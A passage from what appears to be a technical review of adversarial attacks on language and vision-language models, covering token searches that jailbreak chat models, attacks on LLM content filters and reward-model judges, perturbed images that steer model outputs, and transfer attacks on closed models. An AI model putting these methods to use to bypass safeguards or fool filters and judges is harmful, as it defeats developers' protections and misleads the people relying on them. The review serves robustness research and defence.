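| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
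| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

GBDA, which had reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.5%, almost always failed here. The two results are compatible because making a classifier assign a news article any wrong topic is far easier than making a chatbot write one particular phrase.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak for Vicuna's low figures to show that its training had made it robust. To test the attacks, they needed cases in which a solution certainly existed, so they first found solutions by brute force. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the likely next token is a closing bracket. The researchers tried up to a million different openings for each piece of text and noted which continuation came up least often, roughly once in a million. The attack then had to find an opening, not necessarily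 the same one, that produced this continuation.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even when the attacker could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their results on Vicuna were not evidence that it was robust. Earlier attacks had failed against defensive distillation for a comparable reason.

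The tests were also limited in that the rare continuations were harmless, the model was GPT-2 because brute force on a larger one would have taken too much computation, and neither attack had been designed to control output from a distance. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, based on the failed searches and the ease with which altered images made similar models produce offensive text. The image results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because an embedding that comes from an image need not match any token, so harmful embeddings could have existed even if harmful strings did not.

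The conjecture soon proved correct. Later in 2023 Zou and colleagues published a stronger token search. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), it produced effective adversarial prompts automatically, and some of them also worked on other models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a further improved search against three open chat models without added defences, using 50 harmful requests, and recorded no refusals. They identified refusals by their wording, so a useless answer that was not a refusal would have counted as a success. Even so, the lack of refusals from all three models is strong evidence that safety training alone does not protect such models against this kind of search.

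The same experiments suggest that gradients help little with text. On one model behind a filter for unnatural text, the search succeeded 88.0% of the time without gradients and 42.7% of the time when it used them to pick candidates. The gap is uncertain because success rates in the three runs with gradients ranged from 4% to 82%, and the filter may have made the gradients less reliable.

Designing such searches no longer requires a specialist at every step. *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that invents, programs and tests new search algorithms for attacks on language models, starting from a collection of existing ones. Computed attacks on text are well established in research, where the attacker has the weights and plenty of computing time, but elsewhere written instructions still take less effort.

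### How much of the input the attacker controls

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) hypothesizes that a model is open to attack because its input space is much larger than its output space, which would explain both why images are easy to attack and why text is hard. An ImageNet classifier takes in 150,528 values and chooses among 1,000 labels, which is about 10 bits of output. With so many more input directions than labels, Fort argues, the regions for different labels border one another almost everywhere, so a short step in the right direction can reach any of them. If possible outputs far outnumbered input directions, most outputs would have no region near a given input.

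This is easier to test on language models than on image classifiers, which can't easily be given billions of labels. A continuation of t tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000ᵗ possibilities, so the experimenter can increase the number of possible outputs by asking for a longer continuation. The experimenter can also enlarge the input space by letting the attacker alter more embeddings.

Fort did both. He filled the context with random tokens, chose a random target continuation, and used gradient descent to alter the first few embeddings until the model produced exactly that continuation. There was no limit on the size of the change. For each number of altered embeddings he recorded the length of continuation at which half of the attacks succeeded, and found

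longest controllable continuation = κ × f × a / n,

where a is the number of embeddings under the attacker's control, f is the fraction of the numbers in each that the attacker may change, n is the number of different contexts on which the same change has to work at once, and κ is a constant for each model. Halving f had about the same effect as halving a or doubling n. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, twelve different combinations all lay on the line that the formula predicts.

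The smallest of the models he attacked from the Pythia family, with 70 million parameters, allows a direct comparison of embeddings and tokens. Each of its embeddings holds 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits in all. (Fort's paper misprints the exponent as 2,048 at this point.) A token is one choice out of 50,304, which is about 15.6 bits. By altering one embedding, the attacker could fix about 24 tokens of output, or roughly 378 bits. That comes to

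8,192 / 378 ≈ 21.7 bits of input for each bit of output.

To attack the tokens, Fort went through the positions in order, tried every vocabulary token in each, and kept the best one. Controlling one output token required replacing about 12 input tokens, controlling two required about 17, and controlling four required about 33. He summarises this as roughly 8 input tokens for each output token.

| What the attacker controls | Bits available | Output tokens fixed | Input bits per output bit |
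|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding | 8,192 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| One token | 15.6 | 0.12 | 8.3 |

One embedding was therefore about 200 times as powerful as one token, and it holds about 520 times as many bits. Fort considers these two ratios close for such a simple theory, and concludes that turning text into tokens is a strong defence because it shrinks the space the attacker can move in. Tokens gave the attacker more control per bit, which Fort finds unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary embeddings.

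Some relation of this kind follows from counting alone. With B bits of choice an attacker can send at most 2ᴮ different inputs, and so can't force more than 2ᴮ different outputs. What Fort's measurements add is that the eight models he tested come within a factor of 15 to 49 of this limit, although the largest has about 85 times as many parameters as the smallest:

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per embedding | Output tokens fixed by one embedding | Input bits per output bit |
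|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

The regularity holds best within the Pythia family, but even there the largest model gave the attacker less control than the next largest, despite having longer embeddings. Outside the family, Phi-1 needed about three times as many bits as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose embeddings are the same length. The comparison between tokens and embeddings is also less exact than the table suggests. Fort suspects that trained models don't make full use of all 16 bits. If the 70-million-parameter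 model effectively used about 6 of them, its two ratios would agree exactly, so the theory can fit a range of results. His token search also made only one pass, and a better search would probably need fewer than 8 tokens.

The hypothesis has trouble explaining adversarial examples in general. Nakkiran's task, discussed earlier, of telling almost black images from almost white ones has 3,072 inputs and two outputs, yet a linear classifier solves it robustly. An input much larger than the output gives an attacker many possible changes to try, but whether the attack succeeds also depends on what the model has learned.

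The argument from size is on firmer ground when it comes to text and images. The following comparison is a simple calculation that does not appear in Fort's paper. A string of 30 freely chosen tokens carries

30 × 15.6 ≈ 470 bits.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels whose values may each move by up to 8 steps out of 255, every value has 17 possible settings, or about 4.09 bits. The whole image then carries

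150,528 × 4.09 ≈ 615,000 bits,

some 1,300 times as much. This is an upper bound. Values close to 0 or 255 have less room to move, and an image encoder discards a good deal of fine detail before the language model receives anything. Fort's ratios can't convert the figure into a number of output tokens either, since he altered embeddings directly and without a size limit. But if 99% of the image's capacity were lost on the way, the attacker would still have about 13 times as much as with the string, in a picture that looks unchanged.

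Fort mentions two kinds of system that let outsiders influence a model's embeddings without going through tokens. One inserts pictures among the text as embeddings, and the other retrieves documents and adds them as embeddings instead of words. In either case, distance between the altered embedding and the answer gives little protection. In the 70-million-parameter model, an altered embedding had its full effect with up to 100 tokens of unrelated text between it and the answer, and could still control about 8 output tokens with 2,000 in between.

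### Language models as filters and judges

Most of the obstacles are absent when a language model is used to classify text. A content filter gives one of two answers, one of which is correct. The attacker wants the message to keep its meaning for human readers, so simply adding an instruction to the model often cannot replace rewording the message. The OWASP AI Exchange lists an example of evasion in which someone changes a few words in an offensive message and gets it past a forum's filter, which is a large language model. The spammers Lowd and Meek studied were in much the same situation, but they faced a far less capable filter.

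It is hard to establish how many words an attacker must change by trying attacks, because a failed search doesn't rule out an attack that the search missed. Chen and colleagues instead calculated how many changes a filter is certain to withstand. They took a filter built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged its verdicts over randomly altered copies of each message. Averaging makes the verdict change slowly as tokens change, which allows a mathematical guarantee. On a set of harmful requests, the guarantee covered about 2 replaced tokens on average. For a filter built on the open model Llama-3-8B, it covered about 6, under the easier assumption that the attacker changes only a passage attached to the message. The filters may withstand more changes than that, but the guarantee for the GPT-4o filter doesn't cover ordinary rewording, which usually changes more than two tokens.

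Developers also use language models as judges, to grade other models' answers during training and testing. These judges give scores, which an attacker needs to steer a search. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. On problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, adding 100 tokens that were chosen to increase the score and contributed no mathematics raised one model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954. On the following year's problems, the score rose from 0.305 to 0.924.

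Two larger judges resisted the attacks much better. The best attack on Skywork-7B raised its score only from 0.287 to 0.352, and Qwen-7B's score fell under attack, from 0.658 to 0.437. The paper suggests that scale gives some protection. But a falling score means the search did worse than adding nothing, as we would expect if the search itself was failing. Given what happened with Vicuna, results from one method are not enough to call these two models robust.

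Filters and judges, like the ranking models of search engines, assign a number to a text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* argues that researchers have studied attacks on these models separately even though the attacks exploit similar flaws. HotFlip, an early attack on text classifiers, used gradients to propose replacements in the text. Researchers later used it to write passages that rank highly for chosen search queries. Taken together, attacks on models that score text are not rare, and a growing number of those models are language models.

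### What people call the attack

How rare evasion seems also depends on how it is defined. If evasion means any deliberate change to a trained model's input that yields an output the attacker wants, every handwritten jailbreak counts, and such attacks are among the most common in AI security. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, call their text strings adversarial examples. NIST's taxonomy uses a narrower definition and lists evasion under predictive AI.

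OWASP's use of the term "evasion" changed between versions of its guide. An early version of the OWASP AI Exchange, apparently from late 2023, told readers with a generative model to ignore evasion as a threat, yet gave jailbreaking a large language model as an example of evasion. A later version, OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use*, omits the example. It acknowledges that a crafted prompt also fools a model through its input, but adds that this is "typically not referred to as an evasion attack, but as direct prompt injection".

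The OWASP AI Exchange's current *AI Security Overview* distinguishes evasion attacks, which mislead a model with data, from prompt injection, which manipulates it with instructions. The distinction no longer depends on the type of model. In the guide's questions for identifying relevant threats, evasion applies to any model that performs a classification task, whether predictive or generative.

Distinguishing evasion from prompt injection is useful to defenders because the countermeasures differ. A limit on the number of queries slows down a search for adversarial examples but does little against an instruction that works the first time. The two are harder to separate in a language model, which receives data and instructions in one stream of tokens. A computed string that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request may contain no readable instruction, while a spam message can mislead a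 classifier by including a sentence that tells the filter to let it through. Two organisations could record either attack under different names, so counts of "evasion" and "prompt injection" are a poor basis for deciding which is more common.

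## How does adding an image encoder bring the exposure back?

In a language model that accepts images, an encoder turns the pixels of each image into a series of embeddings, which the model receives as input. An attacker who controls the pixels can shift those embeddings in tiny steps instead of swapping whole tokens. Every calculation between the pixels and the answer normally has a gradient, so the methods developed against classifiers work again, with the attacker's chosen words as the target instead of a class label. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adding an encoder such as CLIP "substantially expands the attack surface".

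### From pixels to words

Call the pixels x, the encoder's embeddings h, and the projected embeddings that reach the language model e. If the loss L measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂e · ∂e/∂h · ∂h/∂x.

Suppose each stage were a single number. If raising the pixel x by 1 raises h by 3, raising h by 1 raises e by 0.5, and raising e by 1 lowers the loss by 2, then raising x by 1 lowers the loss by 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. In a real model each factor is a large table of such rates, and backpropagation computes their product in one pass.

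An attacker who can only send text can compute the first factor but has no equivalent of the other two. The NIST (2025) taxonomy likewise lists the ability to apply gradient methods directly as an advantage of images.

### A red light that reads as "go"

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, works through a small example. PaliGemma 2, an open model that joins the SigLIP encoder to the language model Gemma 2, receives a photograph of a red traffic light and the question of whether to stop or go. The model answers "stop". The attacker has the model's weights and can alter any pixel in the photograph. The attacker also knows the question but can't change it.

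The attack is projected gradient descent with the loss

L = (logit of "stop") − (logit of "go").

The software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the attacker needs to raise the logit of "go" above those of "stop" and every other token. The last column of the table follows from the logits, since a token whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as probable.

| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Probability of "go" divided by that of "stop" |
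|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 66 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 730 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 3,400 |

The answer flips between steps 4 and 8. Most of the change is in "stop", the word the attacker wants to suppress, which loses 7.6 points between steps 4 and 20, while "go" gains only 1.9.

The target doesn't have to be a sensible answer like "go", because every token in the vocabulary has a logit that the attacker can use in the loss. NVIDIA repeated the attack with "eject" as the target and got that answer. A vision-language model can therefore return a word that the designers of the surrounding system never planned for, whereas a traffic-light classifier with two labels can only err by returning the other label.

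To force a longer answer, the attacker adds up the losses for its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Each term is computed as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens, so the attacker can feed in the whole target at once and get all the terms from one run of the model, without generating any text.

The conditions in this example favor the attacker. NVIDIA also tried altering only a square patch, to simulate a sticker, and found that the patch needed pixel-perfect placement and would be unlikely to work on a real street. The post recommends expectation over transformation to make such patches more robust.

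### The first experiments on open models

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the open models then available, because OpenAI and Google had not yet released their image-reading models to the public. They tested LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, trying to make each model begin its answer with a chosen offensive phrase. Each attack started from an image of random pixels and ran for at most 500 steps of projected gradient descent, with a budget so large that it hardly constrained the search.

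| Model | Success rate | Mean Euclidean size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, also trained on human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |

If an image has 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, these sizes correspond to typical changes of 0.6 to 2.6 grey levels per value. According to the caption of the published results, LLaVA is ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the difference in the results themselves is between 2.9 and 4.5 times. It is also hard to say which of the two versions of MiniGPT-4 is more vulnerable, because their results varied between images by far more than the 0.2 difference between their averages. Training on human feedback evidently did little to make this attack harder.

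LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both use Vicuna as their language model, and the text attacks in the same study succeeded on Vicuna at most 8% of the time. The comparison favours images, since the text attacker could add only 30 tokens while the image attacker could change every pixel. But images also give attackers more freedom in practice, and according to Fort's bit counts, an attacker can do much more with embeddings than with tokens. The pictures were noise to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would notice the change in a real photograph.

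### Attacking the encoder alone

The attacks so far run the whole model, including a language model that may have billions of parameters, at every step. An attacker can skip most of that work by aiming at the embeddings. For an encoder E, an original image x and a perturbation δ, the two versions are

away from the image's own meaning: choose δ to maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖²

towards another image x′: choose δ to minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖²

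An attack on the image encoder gives the language model embeddings that no longer fit the picture, or that resemble those of a different one. An attack that only pushes the embeddings away from the original ones has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original image the distance is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured both versions on four open models. They paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with another chosen at random as the target, and ran the attack for 50 steps. A separate language model then judged whether the one-sentence description of the altered image differed from the original's description or matched the target's. The table converts their budgets of 0.05 and 0.20 into grey levels.

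| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Any other description, 13 grey levels | Target's description, 13 grey levels | Target's description, 51 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

As with image classifiers, it is far easier to make a model describe an image wrongly than to make it give a description the attacker has chosen. The targeted task is hard because images and target descriptions are paired at random, so the attacker might have to get a dog in a meadow described as a bedside lamp. Nearly every targeted attack on Phi-3.5-Vision failed, and quadrupling the perturbation budget didn't help, but untargeted attacks worked almost as well on it as on the other models. The untargeted success rates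 may be somewhat high, because a judge that treats two wordings of the same scene as different will count a harmless rephrasing as a success. Zini and colleagues describe the perturbations as hardly visible, which is plausible at 13 grey levels in a busy photograph but less so at 51, a fifth of the whole brightness range.

Attacking only the image encoder takes much less time and memory than attacking the full model. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The encoder-only attack used 13–16% of the memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, compared with 44–47% for the full-model attack. The full-model attack probably failed because of its settings, since Carlini and colleagues had succeeded through whole models every time. The difference also grows with the size of the language model,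 since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder, which makes up only 0.9% of the model.

One might expect the projector or the language model to absorb the disturbance. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, prove that a projector consisting of a single matrix W can't do so completely. If the attack shifts the encoder's output by at least Δ, the language model's input shifts by at least

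σ_min(W) × Δ,

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any input. With a smallest factor of 0.5, a shift of 10 leaves at least 5. The guarantee requires that factor to be above zero, and it covers only the language model's input, not its answer, so the effect on answers is a matter for experiment. With changes of 2 to 4 grey levels, the attack lowered scores for image captions by as much as 94.5% and accuracy on questions about images by as much as 75.7%.

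Mei and colleagues also found that an attack's effect depends on which embedding it targets. Besides its patch embeddings, CLIP produces one that summarises the whole image. A language model usually takes the patch embeddings, but earlier encoder attacks targeted the summary. According to their theory, an attack that disturbs the summary disturbs the patch embeddings by at most about 3/√n as much, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is about 3/16. Their attack therefore targets the patch embeddings directly.

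### Pictures that match any text

CLIP's training places a picture and its caption close together in one space, so an attacker can also use a text as the target. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, chose a text t and adjusted an image x to minimise

½ ‖E_image(x + δ) − E_text(t)‖².

Most of their tests used ImageBind, which builds on a version of CLIP and represents an image or a text as an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They report that changes a person would not notice were enough to match an image's embedding to that of every text they tried, including nearly 1,000 short comments. Such changes could also give pictures of different things almost the same embedding, or give identical-looking copies of one picture very different embeddings. ImageBind classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of the candidate labels, so the altered pictures changed category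 without any change to the classifier.

Jain and colleagues call inputs of this kind, which look harmless but have the embedding of something unrelated, "adversarial illusions". These inputs directly threaten search engines and filters that compare embeddings. The threat to a vision-language model is less certain, because the 100% success rate is for the summary embedding, and an attack on that embedding affects the patch embeddings only weakly. This may be one reason the targeted attacks of Zini and colleagues, which had to change what a language model wrote, succeeded less than half the time.

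### Many models, few encoders

Training a good image encoder takes hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, so developers often start from a public one. LLaVA uses a version of CLIP, MiniGPT-4 uses another CLIP-family encoder and part of the earlier model BLIP-2, and PaliGemma 2 uses SigLIP. An attacker who downloads the encoder can prepare an image without knowing which language model will process it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studies perturbations that work across CLIP encoders and reports that they also affect vision-language models built on those encoders.

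A system's exposure seems to depend heavily on its encoder. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) kept the language model and projector of LLaVA-1.5 fixed and changed only the encoder. Attacks computed on ordinary CLIP scored 35.0% against the system that used CLIP, but only 0 to 0.6% against systems using three adversarially trained encoders. Those three are harder to attack in general, but that can't fully explain the gap, because attacks computed on one of them transferred much better to the others. A later section discusses such encoders as a defence.

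The second set comes from *Answer It or Not?* by Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), who computed perturbations on BLIP-2 and tested them on three other models. The perturbations changed the answers to 53.8% of the targeted questions on InstructBLIP, a close relative of BLIP-2, 37.3% on MiniGPT-4, which reuses BLIP-2's parts, and 10.4% on LLaVA-1.5, which has a different encoder. The models differ in other ways too, but this order is what we would expect if the attack transfers through shared components.

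Attackers can't always rely on encoder reuse. A developer who continues to train a public encoder changes its gradients, and many companies don't reveal which encoder they use. The next section covers attacks on these closed models.

### When the question changes

A classifier always performs the same task, but a user can ask a vision-language model anything about a picture. An attacker who publishes an altered photograph usually can't know the question in advance.

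In the common design, the encoder processes the image without using the question. A perturbation computed on the encoder alone therefore sends the same faulty embeddings to the language model whatever the user asks. A perturbation computed through the whole model depends on the question used in the search. Mei and colleagues found that such a perturbation computed for captioning had little effect on question answering, and vice versa.

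In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for one perturbation that would make a model answer "unknown" to any question about a picture. They tested three models with changes of up to 16 grey levels and counted an attack as successful only if the answer matched exactly. A perturbation computed with one question rarely worked on others. Computing it with several questions helped, but going beyond about ten added little.

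They got further by making the search harder for themselves. Alongside the image perturbation δ, they added a perturbation η to the embeddings of the question q and adjusted it to make "unknown" less likely:

min over δ, max over η of L(x + δ, q + η; "unknown").

The image perturbation then has to work even against the least favorable wording that η can simulate. The attacker discards η afterwards, and users ask their questions as usual. This method beat the simpler ones on all three models. The target didn't need to be a natural answer, as "metaphor" worked much better than "not sure".

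When Luo and colleagues tried the perturbation on a different picture, or on models with a very different architecture, the success rate was close to zero. It was about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Those two use different language models, which again suggests that the transfer comes from their shared image components.

Bai and colleagues used this dependence on the question to protect privacy. A person who posts a photograph may want to stop models from answering questions about their age or address, but still let them answer questions about the buildings in the background. The search pushes the answers to private questions towards "unknown" while keeping the answers to ordinary ones unchanged. On 200 photographs, BLIP-2 answered "unknown" to 93.0% of private questions and gave nearly its original answer to 92.4% of ordinary ones. Most of these questions were not used in the search.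 Luo and colleagues' method, computed on private questions alone, blocked 91.3% of them but preserved only 55.3% of the ordinary answers.

An encoder-only attack cannot directly make an image's effect depend on the question, because the encoder's output is the same for every question. The attacker needs gradients through the language model to find embeddings that the model will process differently depending on the accompanying text. A more malicious attacker could use the same technique to make an image mislead a model only when a particular subject comes up, so that a few routine questions would not reveal the fault.

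### Pictures turned into discrete tokens

The experiments so far suggest that to exploit the weakness of an image classifier in a generative model, an attacker needs to be able to change the input in small steps, have some way to tell which steps help, and control enough of the input to affect the answer. Models that turn pictures into tokens from a fixed list are a test of the second condition.

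Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, is one example. Its encoder turns a picture into 1,024 vectors, then replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned list, a step called quantisation. Suppose each vector is a single number and the list contains only 0 and 1. Both 0.3 and 0.4 become 0, so a small change between them has no effect and the gradient is zero. The result jumps to 1 at 0.51, but an attacker using backpropagation can't tell from the zero gradient that the jump is near.

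Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this with a "tokenizer shortcut", a small network trained to approximate the replacement step smoothly. They used it to compute gradients and search for images that would make Chameleon comply with harmful requests, with no limit on how distorted the images could be. One version of the shortcut produced embeddings directly, and the other produced probabilities over the image tokens.

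| Type of shortcut | Success with the shortcut in place | Success on the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Probabilities over tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The first column is for a model that the attacker has rebuilt, so the second is the one that matters for a deployed system. The embedding shortcut probably failed there because the search could end on embeddings that no image token has. Attacks on text had already run into the same gap between blended embeddings and those of real tokens.

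A text search on the same requests succeeded 63.8% of the time, which was worse than the images did with the shortcut in place but better than they did on the real model. Rando and colleagues estimate that the image search needed about a third of the computation and altered 1,024 tokens, compared with 20 for the text search. Quantisation therefore removed much, but not all, of the advantage that images usually give an attacker. The images did not transfer to other models.

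Later results are less encouraging about quantisation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* describes an attack that ignores the list of tokens and pushes the vectors as far as possible from their original values before the replacement step. The part of the encoder before that step has ordinary gradients. For attacks on the complete system, the researchers used a simple approximation called the straight-through estimator, which applies quantisation when computing the output but treats it as having no effect when computing the gradient.

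UniTok is an image tokenizer that can also serve as a classifier. Changes of at most 2 grey levels reduced its accuracy to zero on all three sets of photographs tested, where it had been between 67.3% and 99.2%. A language model that used UniTok answered 66.9% of questions about images correctly without an attack, 10.0% with changes of 2 grey levels and 6.4% with changes of 4. An attacker with access to only the tokenizer could also alter a picture so that its vectors were close to those of another picture, and the language model then captioned the other picture instead.

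These attacks had an easier goal than the one on Chameleon, because causing a wrong answer takes less control than overcoming a model's training to refuse. But both studies used a rough approximation of the missing gradient to get past quantisation.

### Sound as another way in

A digital recording is a series of numbers giving the height of a sound wave, often 16,000 for each second of speech. At that rate, ten seconds contain 160,000 values, slightly more than a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each can change by an inaudible amount. A model that accepts audio typically passes these values through an encoder, much as it does pixels, so all three conditions appear to hold.

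Carlini and Wagner exploited this weakness in speech recognition with the altered recordings mentioned earlier, and audio encoders can carry it into multimodal models. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2023 that audio input would give attackers another means of attack. There is less direct evidence for audio than for images. Only 9 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate involve audio.

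### Can the text correct the picture?

A second kind of input could also help a model if it contained enough information to reveal that the other had been altered. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found some evidence of this. The models it tested were generally not robust, but context in the prompt made the attacks less effective. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, performance fell by only 8.10%, compared with 99.73% for the corresponding vision models. Image classification under attack also improved when the prompt asked whether particular objects were present.

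A possible explanation for the ScienceQA result is that the wording of a question often gives away much of the answer, so the picture has less influence. That would not help PaliGemma 2 with the traffic light, where the question contains no information about the colour. It also would not protect against an attacker who includes the text in the search, as Luo and colleagues did.

Extra inputs don't automatically protect a model. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that standard ways of combining inputs fail when an attacker perturbs just one of them, even though the others would have been enough for a correct prediction. Training the models to spot the input that disagreed with the rest made them more robust without reducing their accuracy on clean data. This defence assumes that most of the inputs are unaltered. NIST points to attacks that perturb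 several kinds of input at once, and warns that defences designed for a single altered input are unlikely to withstand them.

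## Do adversarial images work against models whose weights are secret?

Adversarial images work against closed models, whose weights are secret, when the attacker only wants the model to describe the wrong thing. The attacker computes the image using encoders that anyone can download, then shows it to the closed model. In the strongest attacks tested in late 2026, such images made leading closed models describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker, in 17% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, the pictures and the test for success. Images that make a model break its developer's rules seem to transfer far less well. In a study of more than 40 open models, they almost never worked on a model other than the one they were made for.

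### Matching the embedding of another picture

The attack needs two pictures. The attacker alters the source, say a dog on a lawn, so that the model describes the target, say a bowl of fruit. For a source x, a target x′ and surrogate encoders E₁ to Eₘ, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that brings the two embeddings together:

choose δ to maximise (1/m) · Σ cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity and no pixel value may change by more than ε. The encoder-only attacks in the previous section used the victim's own encoder. Here the attacker doesn't know that encoder, and relies on the chance that a change which moves several encoders towards "fruit" will also move one more. The closed model receives only the finished image.

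The simplest version, AttackVLM (2023), matches the whole source to the whole target. It rarely works on current commercial models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 0 to 5% on six of them.

One reason attacks fail to transfer between models may be that the models rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compared the 20% of patches that mattered most to a CLIP encoder with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA, which is built on a version of CLIP. Of the patches in at least one set, about 11% were in both. Random choice would give the same figure, since two random fifths of a picture share 4% of it and together cover 36%. A perturbation concentrated where the surrogate is sensitive can therefore miss the parts the victim uses.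 Their attack puts more of the perturbation on the regions that match a caption of the picture, and they report better transfer than with earlier encoder-only attacks.

At each step, M-Attack (2025) takes a random crop of the source image and a random crop of the target image and brings their embeddings closer together. Like the resized and shifted copies used in transfer attacks on classifiers, the changing crops keep the perturbation from depending on one exact view. Matching small regions also carries over more of the target's details than matching the whole image. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o and other models of that period.

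### Why averaging over crops helps further

Much of M-Attack's computation is wasted because consecutive steps change the image in unrelated directions. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from consecutive crops had a cosine similarity close to zero in the region the crops shared. Even with the target fixed, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the two source crops shared less than 80% of the area they covered together.

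One proposed explanation for why a vision transformer's gradient changes between overlapping crops is its fixed grid of patches. Moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, which changes how much attention each patch receives and therefore the gradient for every pixel. ResNet-50 has no such grid, and its gradient stayed much the same when the crops overlapped heavily.

Their improved method, M-Attack-V2, computes the gradient on ten crops of the source at every step and averages them. Each gradient has a part that all crops share and a part specific to one crop. Averaging keeps the shared part, while the specific parts largely cancel. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient, K the number of crops and ρ the average correlation between the specific parts, then

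variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ρσ² · (K − 1)/K.

With a correlation of 0.1, ten crops reduce the variance to at most 19% of its original value, and a hundred crops to about 11%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few crops. In practice, the similarity between consecutive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

Cropping the target causes a different problem. A small crop of a dog in a park may contain only grass, and the attack then aims at grass for that step. M-Attack-V2 keeps at least 90% of the target in every crop. For variety, it adds two similar photographs from a public collection as secondary targets, and it also uses momentum. Its surrogates are four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 or 32 pixels, a mix chosen because attacks transferred worst between encoders with different patch sizes.

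When Zhao and colleagues removed the averaging, success fell from 58% to 44% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra. Removing momentum lowered success by 12 points on Luna but raised it by 2 on Astra, so the benefit of momentum is less certain.

### Results on commercial models

The main test in the October 2026 version of the paper used 100 pairs of pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The attack ran for 300 steps per image and could change each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models under attack, scored how well each closed model's answer matched the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 was enough to count as a success. The table also includes results for a smaller pixel limit and a check on 1,000 pairs.

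| Closed model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs, budget 8 | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 49% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

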